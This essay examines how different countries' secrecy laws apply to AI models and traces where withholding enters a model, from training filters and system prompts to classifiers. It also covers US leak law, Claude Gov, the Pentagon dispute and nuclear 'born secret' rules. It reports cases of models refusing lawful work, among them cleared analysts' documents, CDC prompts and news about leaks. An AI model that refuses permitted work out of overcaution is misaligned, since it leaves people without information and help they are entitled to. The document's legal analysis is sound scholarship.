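# Whose law defines a secret when AI models serve many countries

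## What makes information a legal secret, and how a model comes to withhold it

A state secret is information that a state's law forbids people to disclose because disclosure could harm the state's security or interests. These laws differ between countries, so an AI model with users in many countries gets questions about information that is secret in some of them but not in others. Suppose a defence ministry writes an internal report on a radar system that performs worse than the supplier promised. Someone leaks the report, and a newspaper in another country publishes the full text online. Three people then give the same model the newspaper's page and ask for a summary. One lives in the ministry's country, one in the newspaper's, and one in an uninvolved country. The first user may be committing an offence just by having the text, which the second can legally read as news.

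The model either summarises the report or refuses all or part of the request. A summary may break the law of the ministry's country, while a refusal keeps the other two users from material they can lawfully read. The model does one or the other even if nobody at the company that built it thought about secrecy law.

Governments have always kept secrets, but statutes to protect them are fairly recent. Nasu (2015), in *State Secrets Law and National Security*, traces the need for them to the nineteenth century, when newspapers found that publishing government secrets increased sales. The paper compares the laws of 108 countries as they stood around 2014. Some have changed since, so the countries named below illustrate types of rule and are not a guide to current law. The survey found harsh secrecy rules in democracies such as Australia, Canada and Japan, not only under authoritarian governments.

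### The questions on which secrecy laws differ

Most of these laws include defence and foreign relations among the subjects that can be secret, so the radar's performance figures would probably qualify almost anywhere, but the chapter on cost overruns might not. Nasu found that "national security" covers more than defence in many countries. Malaysia's statute lists security alongside defence and international relations, Thailand and Indonesia treat economic or financial security as a further ground, and Bulgaria's definition includes fundamental rights and the democratic functioning of the state. Few countries had detailed lists of secret subjects, as Georgia, Lithuania and Moldova did.

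The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), known as the Tshwane Principles, set a stricter standard. Twenty-two organisations drafted them after consulting more than 500 experts. They are not law, but a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe has called on member states to take them into account. Under the principles, a government has no legitimate security interest in hiding its own embarrassment or wrongdoing. If the ministry's real concern is that the cost chapter would embarrass it, the chapter should be open.

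Laws also differ on what makes information secret. Some, including those of Croatia, Israel and Peru, use what Nasu calls source-based protection, in which a designated official decides. The official usually marks the document at a stated level, which makes it classified information in the strict sense. A looser version, used in Singapore, Bangladesh and other countries, also covers anything a public servant received in confidence, whether or not it is marked. Class-based protection makes information secret if it is of a kind listed in the statute, whatever its author intended. Prejudice-based protection covers information only if its release would do damage. Many countries combine these approaches.

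The word "secret" on the cover of the radar report may settle whether it is legally secret in one country but be only weak evidence in another. In Sweden, for example, a secrecy marking is only a warning signal, and officials must examine the document afresh each time someone asks for it, according to the Swedish Ministry of Justice's *Public access to information and secrecy* (2020).

For an AI company, what probably matters most is whom the law binds. Finland, Latvia and Russia had offences aimed at people who learn secrets through public office. In Singapore, Malaysia and India, whose statutes borrow from a British act of 1911, a person could commit an offence merely by receiving an official secret, unless it arrived against their wishes. Indonesia's intelligence law of 2011 punished anyone who disclosed a state secret, even carelessly and even if no harm followed. A developer is nearly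 always an outsider, so an offence that only officials can commit does not apply to it when its model summarises a leaked report. An offence that anyone can commit might cover the developer, the user and a newspaper editor. The Open Society Justice Initiative's principles rule out any penalty for outsiders who receive, hold or publish classified information, so they would exempt all three.

Publishing information on a newspaper's website may not end its secrecy. In common law countries, the duty of confidence, one of the legal grounds for withholding information, in principle does not cover what is already public. Nasu argues that the "mosaic theory" is undermining this exception. According to the theory, an analyst can combine harmless-looking facts into something damaging, which gives a government a reason to protect even facts that anyone could look up. In 2013 an Australian federal judge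 accepted that experts can learn a great deal from small and apparently unconnected pieces of information. A model also combines such pieces when it answers from several documents at once, so a government that believes the theory could object to a summary even if every sentence in it has a public source.

The Tshwane Principles take the opposite view. Once information is generally available, lawfully or not, they would presume that any attempt to stop further publication is invalid. They define "generally available" as spread so widely that no practical measure could keep the information secret. A report posted an hour ago on one newspaper's site may not yet qualify.

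Laws differ in how likely it must be that disclosure would cause harm. India's access law allowed officials to withhold security information only if disclosure "would" do damage. New Zealand's test is "would be likely", which its Court of Appeal has read as no more than a distinct or significant possibility. In Germany and Poland it was enough that disclosure "may" or "could" do harm. Where secrecy rests on an official's decision or a statutory list, there is normally no harm test. Most of these tests govern what an authority may withhold, and whether a prosecutor must prove harm is a separate matter. Serbia's criminal code did make harm, or the possibility of it, part of the offence. But Nasu observes that in practice the state's own authorities assess the damage, including in democracies. A developer that wanted its model to apply a harm test would have to guess what those authorities would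 decide.

Finally, every system allows some lawful disclosure, whether by authorisation, through a reporting channel or under a public-interest defence. The defence matters because criminal penalties are so common. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Only in America?* describes a survey of 20 European countries, all of which had criminal penalties for disclosing classified security information. Denmark exempted a person who disclosed a state secret in the "obvious public interest". Thailand protected officials who acted reasonably and in good faith for an overriding public interest. Canada and the United Kingdom offered no such defence where national security was at stake. Brazil, Guatemala and Mexico addressed part of the problem earlier, by barring authorities from withholding information about human rights violations. Whether the person who leaked the radar report has a defence will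 often depend on what that person knew and whom they told first, neither of which appears in the text the model receives.

### Laws that start from openness

Some laws treat a government document as possibly secret until someone clears it, while others presume that official information, meaning information that public bodies hold, is open.

Sweden enacted the world's first freedom of information act in 1766 (Banisar 2006). The right of access is now part of the Freedom of the Press Act, one of the country's fundamental laws. Anyone may read a document that a public authority holds and has either received or drawn up, except for most drafts and working notes. The authority normally may not ask who wants the document or why. Parliament can restrict access only to protect certain interests, and the Government Offices of Sweden's *The principle of public access to official documents* lists seven,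 from the security of the realm to the preservation of animal and plant species.

Officials examine a request in a fixed order, which the Swedish Ministry of Justice sets out. The official first looks for a secrecy provision that covers the information. If there is none, the document is public. If there is one, the official usually has to estimate the damage that release would do, because most provisions contain a damage test. Under the "straight" test, information is public unless there is reason to expect damage. Under the "reverse" test, which protects the clients of social services, for example, information is secret unless release is clearly harmless. Even if the official expects damage, another provision may override the secrecy, or the authority may be able to release the document on conditions, such as a ban on publishing it. When only part of a document is secret, the authority must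 release the rest.

In certain cases, Swedish law lets a public employee tell a journalist secret information aloud for publication, but never hand over the secret document that contains it. The laws above have no obvious counterpart to this rule. The ministry says the rule exists because secrecy rules do not always leave officials enough room to contribute to public debate. Espionage and other serious offences against the state remain crimes either way. Such a rule is hard to translate into an instruction for a model, because summarizing a leaked document is partly like telling someone the information and partly like handing over the document.

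New Zealand's *Official Information Act 1982* repealed the Official Secrets Act 1951 and replaced its presumption of secrecy with a principle of availability, under which officials must release information unless they have good reason to withhold it. In 1988 the country's Court of Appeal said the Act deserved to rank as "a constitutional measure" (quoted in Banisar, 2006, *New Zealand*). Some reasons for withholding are conclusive, according to the New Zealand Ombudsman's guidance for officials (2025), so an authority can withhold the information once one of them applies. These include likely prejudice to security, defence or international relations. Other reasons, such as protecting frank advice to ministers, give way if the public interest in release outweighs them. An agency may also decline to confirm or deny that information exists if even admitting it would do damage.

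New Zealand's Act gives the right to request information only to citizens, permanent residents, people who are in the country, and companies incorporated or doing business there. One of its conclusive reasons for withholding protects information that other governments have given New Zealand in confidence. If the foreign ministry had shared its radar report with Wellington, New Zealand officials could probably refuse to release it.

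These statutes bind public bodies and a few others, and they do not oblige an AI company to answer anyone's questions. But they show that a model which treats "internal government document" as a warning sign follows one legal tradition while ignoring another.

Trade secrets and personal privacy are related kinds of confidentiality that raise different problems. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that a business keeps from its competitors, and keeping it secret protects the owner's interest rather than the state's. Personal privacy protects the person the information describes, and in Sweden that person can usually waive the protection.

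### Where a rule enters a model

A statute changes a model's behaviour only if someone builds the rule in or training produces it by accident. This can happen in five main places. At each, it matters whether the rule can differ from country to country and whether it survives in an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (its "weights") the developer publishes so that anyone can run and alter a copy anywhere. The answers below are inferred from how the parts fit together, not from tests of models on state secrets.

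The earliest place to withhold information is the training data, the text a language model learns from. Before training starts, the developer can remove documents by source, by keyword or with software that recognises certain topics. A model that was not trained on the radar report, or any article about it, cannot recite it. This kind of rule cannot vary by country unless the developer trains separate models, because the same weights serve everyone. It lasts better in an open-weight copy than any other kind, because there is no hidden knowledge to recover, although whoever holds the copy can add the missing text by training it further. Filtering does not stop a model from fulfilling the request in the example, because the users supply the newspaper's page themselves and a model can summarise a document it was not trained on.

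The next stage of training is fine-tuning, in which the developer rewards some answers and discourages others. Many refusals begin at this stage. The developer may guide this training with a model specification, a written account of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes training models toward its specification and evaluating them against it. The rules that users cannot override include limits meant to keep models from breaking laws. OpenAI also concedes that its released models do not fully match the document. Training lags behind the text, it sometimes teaches behaviour that nobody intended, and a model may apply a lesson in situations where it does not belong. That last failure can easily create a secrecy rule nobody chose. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse help with stealing classified files and find that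 it also refuses to discuss a news story about them.

Fine-tuned behaviour is the same everywhere by default. A developer could train a model to behave differently for users in different countries, but the conversation would then have to indicate where the user is, and the user's language is a poor guide to location. An open-weight copy keeps its fine-tuned refusals until someone trains them away, which usually takes far less effort than building the model.

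The system prompt is much easier to change. It is a block of instructions that the company running the service places before the user's first message. Within minutes of a government's complaint, the company can add a line for users in the ministry's country ("do not discuss the contents of leaked defence documents") and leave it out elsewhere. These instructions do not apply to an open-weight copy, because whoever runs the copy writes their own system prompt or uses none.

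A classifier is a separate program that sorts requests or answers into categories such as allowed and blocked. It may stop a request before it reaches the model or cut off an answer halfway through, even if the model would otherwise have answered. Classifiers can vary by country about as easily as system prompts can, since an operator can switch one on, or make it stricter, for only some users. A classifier is not part of the model's weights, so even if a developer publishes one alongside an open-weight model, the person who downloads both decides whether to run it.

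The bluntest tool is choosing which countries to serve. A company can turn away users who appear to be in a particular country, judging by their internet address, phone number or payment card. This lets access vary by country, but it withholds everything the model offers, including cooking advice as well as the radar report. Geoblocking in the narrower sense, which withholds only particular content from users in one place, needs one of the more selective tools above. Neither method has much effect on an open-weight model once copies are in circulation.

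These mechanisms are hard to tell apart from the outside. A refusal could come from fine-tuning, the system prompt or a classifier. A filtered model, if asked about the report without the text, may say that it knows of no such document or make something up instead of refusing. Researchers who test a commercial service therefore measure the combined effect of all these mechanisms. With an open-weight copy, they can at least remove the system prompt and the classifier and see how the model behaves without them.

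### True conflicts and differences in strictness

Lawyers often reserve the term "true conflict of laws" for cases where obeying one country's law means breaking another's. The ministry's country and the newspaper's country may therefore have different laws about the radar report without a true conflict. If one law forbids what the other merely permits, a person can obey both by following the stricter one.

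The leading American case, Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California (1993), concerned insurance rather than secrets. Nineteen state attorneys general accused foreign reinsurers, firms that sell insurance to insurers, of conspiring to drive certain environmental insurance policies off the American market. The reinsurers replied that their coordination was lawful where it took place, mainly in the United Kingdom. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*, by a former Supreme Court clerk who worked on the case, describes the justices' five-to-four split. The majority found no true conflict because British law did not require what American law prohibited, so the reinsurers could have complied with both by not coordinating.

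The four dissenters would have weighed factors such as where the conduct took place and each country's interest in regulating it, and would have dismissed the claims. In 2004, the Supreme Court called such case-by-case weighing "too complex to prove workable". But under the majority's test, it can be hard to establish what a foreign law compels. In a later case about vitamin C, a federal appeals court dismissed price-fixing claims against Chinese companies on the ground that Chinese law had required them to coordinate prices. The former clerk thinks the court was wrong because the companies had not shown that they were likely to face severe sanctions at home, or that they had tried in good faith to avoid the conflict.

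Under the majority's definition, the radar report presents no true conflict. The ministry's country forbids disclosure and the newspaper's country allows it, so a developer that refuses all three users breaks neither law. A true conflict would exist only if a law required the developer to answer, for example through a court order to restore the summary or a statute that bars companies from applying foreign secrecy rules to local users. The Swedish and New Zealand acts do require disclosure, but only by public bodies. Even for those bodies, the exceptions for foreign relations and for information received in confidence let officials avoid many clashes.

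Since most disagreements about secrecy are of this milder kind, refusing everyone will usually look safe to a company's lawyers. But users who had every right to read the report are then refused too, and the strictest government ends up setting the rule for people it does not govern. A company that wants to avoid this has to let its answers vary by country, which the system prompt and the classifier make technically easy. It must then choose a connecting factor, the fact that ties a request to one country's law. This could be the location of the user, the developer or the server, and for the user in the ministry's country, those may be three different countries.

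## United States: leaked classified documents and models built for government

American law punishes officials who leak secrets but leaves newspapers largely free to publish them. A model that refuses to discuss any text marked "Top Secret" therefore applies to every reader a duty that falls mainly on government employees and contractors. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced separate versions for US national security agencies that refuse less often when given classified material. This is some indirect evidence that the versions everyone else uses refuse such material more often.

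### How a document becomes classified

Presidents created the general system for classifying documents through executive orders, which are instructions to the executive branch. Nuclear weapon information has its own statute. President Obama signed the order described here, Executive Order 13526, in December 2009. No president had replaced it by 2025, though any could have done so without a vote in Congress.

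Under the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have classification authority. The government must own, produce or control the information. The information must fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence activities and foreign relations. And the official must be able to describe damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Information is classified as Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage" and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". The system combines the three approaches that Nasu distinguished, since it requires an official's decision, a listed subject and a prediction of harm.

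The order bars officials from classifying anything to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency or to prevent embarrassment, much as the Tshwane Principles would. But the ban depends on the official's purpose, which is hard to prove from the document.

A leak does not declassify a document. After WikiLeaks and several newspapers began publishing American diplomatic cables in late 2010, the White House budget office told agencies that the cables were still classified. Federal employees without authorisation were not to read them on unclassified government computers, while members of the public could read them. So even inside the United States, the correct way for a model to treat such a cable depends on who is asking, which the model usually cannot check.

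### Whom the Espionage Act covers

People who break the classification order risk a reprimand, the loss of their security clearance or dismissal. Prison sentences come from criminal statutes, chiefly the Espionage Act of 1917. The Act is older than the modern classification system, and its main provision protects "information relating to the national defense" without mentioning classification. A classification marking is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the Act applies.

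Under the Espionage Act, anyone who has a national defence document without authorisation commits an offence by willfully passing it to a person not entitled to receive it, or by willfully keeping it instead of handing it to the government. The maximum sentence is ten years. If the charge concerns information rather than a physical document, prosecutors must also show that the person had reason to believe the information could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Read literally, the Act could cover a reporter with a leaked file, and perhaps a reader who saves a copy.

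Courts have narrowed the Espionage Act somewhat. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had compiled reports on the American aviation industry and sent them to Germany. He had worked from magazines, technical catalogues and other sources that the armed forces had never tried to keep secret. The ruling is hard to reconcile with the mosaic theory, and it would help a developer whose model had assembled an answer from openly published material. It would help less if the answer came from a leaked file, because the government did try to keep that file secret.

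The United States has no official secrets act, a general law making it a crime to disclose any classified document, whatever it contains. In 2000 Congress passed a bill that would have made it a felony for officials and others with authorised access to disclose classified information, but President Clinton vetoed it. Narrower statutes cover some kinds of information. One expressly makes it a crime to publish classified information about codes and communications intelligence, so publishing a leaked intercept carries more legal risk than publishing a leaked diplomatic cable.

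In practice, prosecutors have charged the people who leak. Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, gave satellite photographs of a Soviet shipyard to the British magazine *Jane's Defence Weekly* in 1984. A jury convicted him and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 1988, but prosecutors did not charge the magazine. Officials who want to report wrongdoing can use channels inside government and in Congress, but these channels do not include the press.

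People outside government still face some risk of prosecution. In 2005 the government charged two lobbyists, Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, with conspiring to receive defence information from officials and pass it on. The trial judge accepted that the Espionage Act could apply to people who had never worked for the government, but he set demanding requirements for proving what the defendants knew and intended. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2009.

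### Stopping publication and punishing it afterwards

In June 1971 *The New York Times* began printing extracts from the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on the study, had copied it. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *Times*, and then *The Washington Post*, from publishing more. Seventeen days after the first article, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers in *New York Times Co. v. United States*.

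The court's brief joint opinion held that any "prior restraint", an order forbidding publication in advance, comes with a heavy presumption that it is unconstitutional, and that the government had not overcome it. Every justice also wrote separately. Justice Stewart would have allowed an order only where disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people. Justice White agreed that the newspapers should win but warned that the government might still be able to prosecute them after publication.

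The government never did prosecute them. It did charge Ellsberg, and a judge threw out the case in 1973 because of government misconduct.

The Supreme Court came closer to the question of punishment in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). Someone had illegally recorded a telephone call between two union negotiators, and a radio host broadcast the tape. The court held that the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press covered the host, because he had taken no part in the recording and the call was of public concern. Many lawyers think the same reasoning protects a newspaper that prints a leaked document it did not help steal, though the case did not involve classified information.

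The freedom to print leaks therefore rests partly on constitutional law and partly on prosecutors' restraint. If the radar report were American, the official who leaked it could go to prison, but a newspaper could probably print it, and its readers would face little legal risk. If courts treated a model's answers as protected speech, they would presume that an order forbidding a developer to let its model summarise the report was unconstitutional, as they would with an order against a newspaper.

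The prosecution of Julian Assange, the Australian founder of WikiLeaks, could have tested how far the government can go in punishing publication. American prosecutors brought eighteen charges, seventeen of them under the Espionage Act. Three were for publishing documents that named people who had given information to American forces or diplomats. In June 2024 Assange pleaded guilty to one count of conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information. The judge sentenced him to the roughly five years he had already spent in a British prison.

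Julian Assange's guilty plea set no precedent, so it remains unsettled whether the government can punish someone purely for publishing a secret. The line between receiving a leak and soliciting one is also unclear. Assange admitted encouraging a source to supply classified material, which many national security reporters also do. Prosecutors treated the Espionage Act as covering him even though he was a foreigner who had published from outside the United States, so an AI company abroad could not be sure that the Act did not apply to it.

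Even so, the cases suggest a distinction that a model could follow. Summarising a leaked document that a newspaper has already published is far from the conduct American prosecutors have pursued, while helping a user persuade an official to copy secret files is much closer to it. A model that reacts mainly to the words "Top Secret" will get both wrong, because the published document has the marking and the request probably does not.

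### Claude Gov and what it suggests about public models

Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025 as a set of custom models for US national security customers only. It listed "improved handling of classified materials" first among the models' advantages, explaining that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". It also promised a better understanding of intelligence and defence documents, languages important to national security, and cybersecurity data. A person familiar with the product said the models could run in top secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*.

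The people using Claude Gov are cleared to read the documents they give it, so refusing to summarise one protects no secret. Anthropic presented fewer refusals as an improvement, which implies that its ordinary models had been refusing at least some of this lawful work. If those models also refuse when a member of the public pastes in a leaked cable from a news site, they are more cautious than American law requires an ordinary reader to be.

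Anthropic's claim that its government models refuse less concerned real classified material on government systems, not published leaks. The claim came with no refusal rates, test questions or baseline, so the reduction could be large or small. Anthropic also left the cause of the earlier refusals unexplained. An intelligence report may discuss explosives, hacking tools or a particular person's location, and a model may refuse to engage with any of those even when the page has no classification marking.

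The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described another possible cause in a later dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the court explained that the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. So an analyst who moved from the commercial service to Claude Gov might meet fewer refusals even if the two models had identical training.

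The same court described a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The commercial model refused some of the CDC's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem. Nothing in the court's account suggests that classified documents were involved. Safeguards against the misuse of biology are a more likely explanation, given what the agency does. The episode shows that a public model can refuse a government body's legitimate work for reasons unrelated to secrecy, which is a good reason not to read too much into Anthropic's phrase.

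A fairly simple experiment could separate the possible causes of a refusal. A researcher could ask a model to summarise a leaked document that newspapers have published, with and without its markings, then add the same markings to a harmless text such as a canteen menu. If the model refused the menu, that would show it reacts to the markings. If it refused both versions of the leaked document, the subject would more likely be the cause. The researcher would also need to compare pasted text with questions the model must answer from memory, since developers may treat them differently. OpenAI, for example, makes an exception for text the user supplies.

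Claude Gov also shows how a developer can vary its rules by customer rather than by the user's country. A defence official in another country may be allowed under local law to summarise that country's secret radar report, but cannot use Claude Gov. The official has to use another model, perhaps the public Claude with whatever caution it has.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using Claude Gov since March 2025, three months before the public announcement. Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting process for a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's usage policy for defence work was looser than its commercial policy and allowed analysis of foreign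 intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the department used the model.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute was about how the government could use the model rather than about secret documents, but it shows what "follow the law" can mean when the customer is a state. The Pentagon wanted American law to be the only limit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that some AI-driven surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with the technology, according to Security Management's *Anthropic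 Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*. Congress had not legislated on military AI, and the main limits on autonomous weapons were the Pentagon's own policies, which it could rewrite.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. In August the court in California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The judge noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model.

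In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute. In the majority's view, weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

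The Pentagon began moving its classified work from Anthropic's models to other companies' before the courts had finished. The under secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of it had moved by 10 September, including everything on Maven, the Pentagon's main system for analysing intelligence data. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. In early October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story Prensa Libre carried as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

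Agencies outside the Pentagon may still be using Claude Gov. After the first rulings in the spring, MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could keep working with those agencies while the lawsuits continued.

### A request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon also negotiated with OpenAI over how often a model may refuse. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that the news site obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The document lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". It gives no figure for those rates and does not mention secret documents, so the refusals could equally concern targeting or cyberattacks.

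OpenAI denies agreeing to this. Its spokesperson said the department had proposed the language in a draft, OpenAI had rejected it, and the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and days after that said it was not the final text. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright. Neither side has produced the full signed contract. In a later agreement covering classified networks, the text under the same heading is blacked out.

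The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted but weak evidence of what OpenAI accepted. Together with Claude Gov, it suggests that the American government sees refusals by commercial models as an obstacle to its work. Neither shows whether the government wants the public versions to refuse more or less when people ask about leaks.

### Training models on classified material

Until 2026, models in classified settings could read secret documents but were not trained on them. In March 2026, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. The magazine, quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, warned that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models. According to The Decoder,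 the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need a security clearance to see any of it. Officials planned to test the training on unclassified data first.

An analyst who gives Claude Gov a document already has the text, so a summary reveals little. But a model trained on thousands of secret reports could tell an analyst things from files that the analyst has no permission to open. American rules require a "need to know" the particular information as well as a clearance, and a single set of weights does not keep one operation's files apart from another's. The Pentagon would have to train separate models for separate groups of users, or rely on the model's refusals to enforce each user's access limits. The weights would probably have to be classified too, at the level of the most sensitive material that anyone could extract from them.

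## United States: nuclear weapon information and cryptographic findings

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, an AI model might produce a secret even if it was trained only on public text, because the Act protects nuclear weapon information no matter who works it out. No comparable statute covers mathematics. Yet when AI models found weaknesses in widely used encryption in 2026, the companies behind them told the American government first and kept their methods secret, though apparently no law required this.

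### Secret from the moment it exists

Information is ordinarily classified only when an official decides to classify it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, however, "restricted data" are secret unless the government declassifies them. The Act defines these as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. Since the 1950s, the government has declassified much of the energy data to promote civil nuclear power.

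Lawyers call such information "born secret", though the phrase is not in the Act. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, give the example of a Princeton undergraduate whose independent discovery is restricted data, just as it would be if made in a government laboratory. This is a very pure form of what Nasu called class-based protection, since it requires no official, marking or prediction of harm.

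Disclosing restricted data is a crime only if the person intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, or has "reason to believe" that someone will use the data that way. The maximum sentence is life in prison in the first case and ten years in the second. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction against anyone who is "about to" break the Act. In 1979 the government used this power against a magazine.

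### United States v. Progressive

Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate on nuclear weapons. He interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees, read public sources, and wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, about how a hydrogen bomb works. The department saw a draft and offered to rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued.

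The government's lawyers accepted that the underlying science was in the public domain, but argued that the danger lay in presenting "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". This argument is close to the mosaic theory.

Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide. He distinguished it from the Pentagon Papers because those were historical and no statute had authorised a court to suppress them.

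The injunction lasted about six months. In September a small Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much the same ideas. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. Because no appeals court ruled on the injunction, the decision binds no other court, and whether the born-secret rule is constitutional remains unsettled.

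### Could a model's answer be restricted data?

A language model does roughly what Morland did, but faster. It takes in a large amount of public text and combines facts that nobody had combined before. Zhang and Henderson argue that if a model tells a user how to build a nuclear weapon, it may be communicating restricted data. The Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could then subpoena the developer to examine the model's outputs.

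They extend the argument, more tentatively, to open-weight models. A company that runs its own model can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers are secret. If the weights are public and anyone can extract the information from them, the weights themselves might be restricted data from the moment training encoded the information. Publishing them would then be an irreversible disclosure to the whole world.

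This part of the argument seems right about the danger but leaves open the hard question of what it means for a model's weights to contain a secret. A model might recite a design after one question, or it might need weeks of guidance from someone who already knows most of the physics. A good university library also "contains" the design in the second sense. Zhang and Henderson raise a version of this problem when they ask at what point an AI system that does its own research has synthesised something classified.

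A prosecutor would have trouble proving intent. The law would look at what the developer knew, since a model has no legal intent of its own. Zhang and Henderson cite the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic's statement in October 2024 that models were "substantially closer" to posing real risks in areas that include nuclear weapons. They also read Judge Warren as having treated "reason to believe" as settled once the government had shown that the information was dangerous. But Warren was ruling on a temporary order, for which the government had to show only that it would probably win. And a warning about models in general falls well short of reason to believe that someone will use a particular answer against the United States. The case would be much stronger against a developer that released a model after its own tests had produced weapon designs. A company that tests its models carefully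 therefore creates evidence against itself that it could avoid by not testing.

Reliance on public sources is a weaker defence under the Atomic Energy Act than under the Espionage Act, where it succeeded for Heine. The Atomic Energy Act has no exception for published data, and Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" of liability even if a model has drawn only on public material. That is probably too strong for most answers. Warren found that some of the concepts in Morland's article were not publicly available, whereas a model that paraphrases an encyclopaedia adds nothing to what is already public. A model may also repeat the large body of material that the Energy Department has declassified. An answer would most resemble Morland's article if it connected scattered facts into something new and correct, and only a person with access to restricted data could confirm that it was correct.

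Zhang and Henderson leave out free speech, which would probably be a developer's main defense. The presumption against prior restraint applies to nuclear information as well. Warren held that the government had overcome it, but that was one trial judge's ruling on one article. A law that can stop people from sharing their own calculations restricts speech far more than one that punishes officials for breaking a promise of secrecy. But courts have not settled whether a model's output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Morland was also making a political argument, which a technical answer in a private chat usually does not contain.

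An injunction against a developer would also be harder to write, because it would have to cover answers the model has not yet given, whereas Warren could read the article before blocking it. The developer would probably comply by having the model refuse much more than the order required.

The Act may also limit what American states can do. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable if their models helped cause mass casualties with nuclear or other weapons. The governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson think federal law might have overridden its nuclear provisions anyway, because Congress may have left the states no room to regulate nuclear information.

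Even a developer that accepts the whole argument cannot comply just by reading the statute. The Energy Department publishes lists of what it has declassified, but its detailed guides to what is still secret are largely classified, so someone with a clearance has to tell the company what is covered. Zhang and Henderson suspect that informal talks with the government may work for a handful of large developers but not for the smaller ones that will reach the same capabilities later. They want published thresholds and a clear process.

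### A classifier built from a government list

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear arsenal. The agency's staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators meant to separate conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it and use it to build a classifier.

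Anthropic explains in its account of the project that testing the classifier was awkward because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations. They used synthetic data instead. Anthropic generated hundreds of prompts, some concerning and some benign, from examples the NNSA supplied. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

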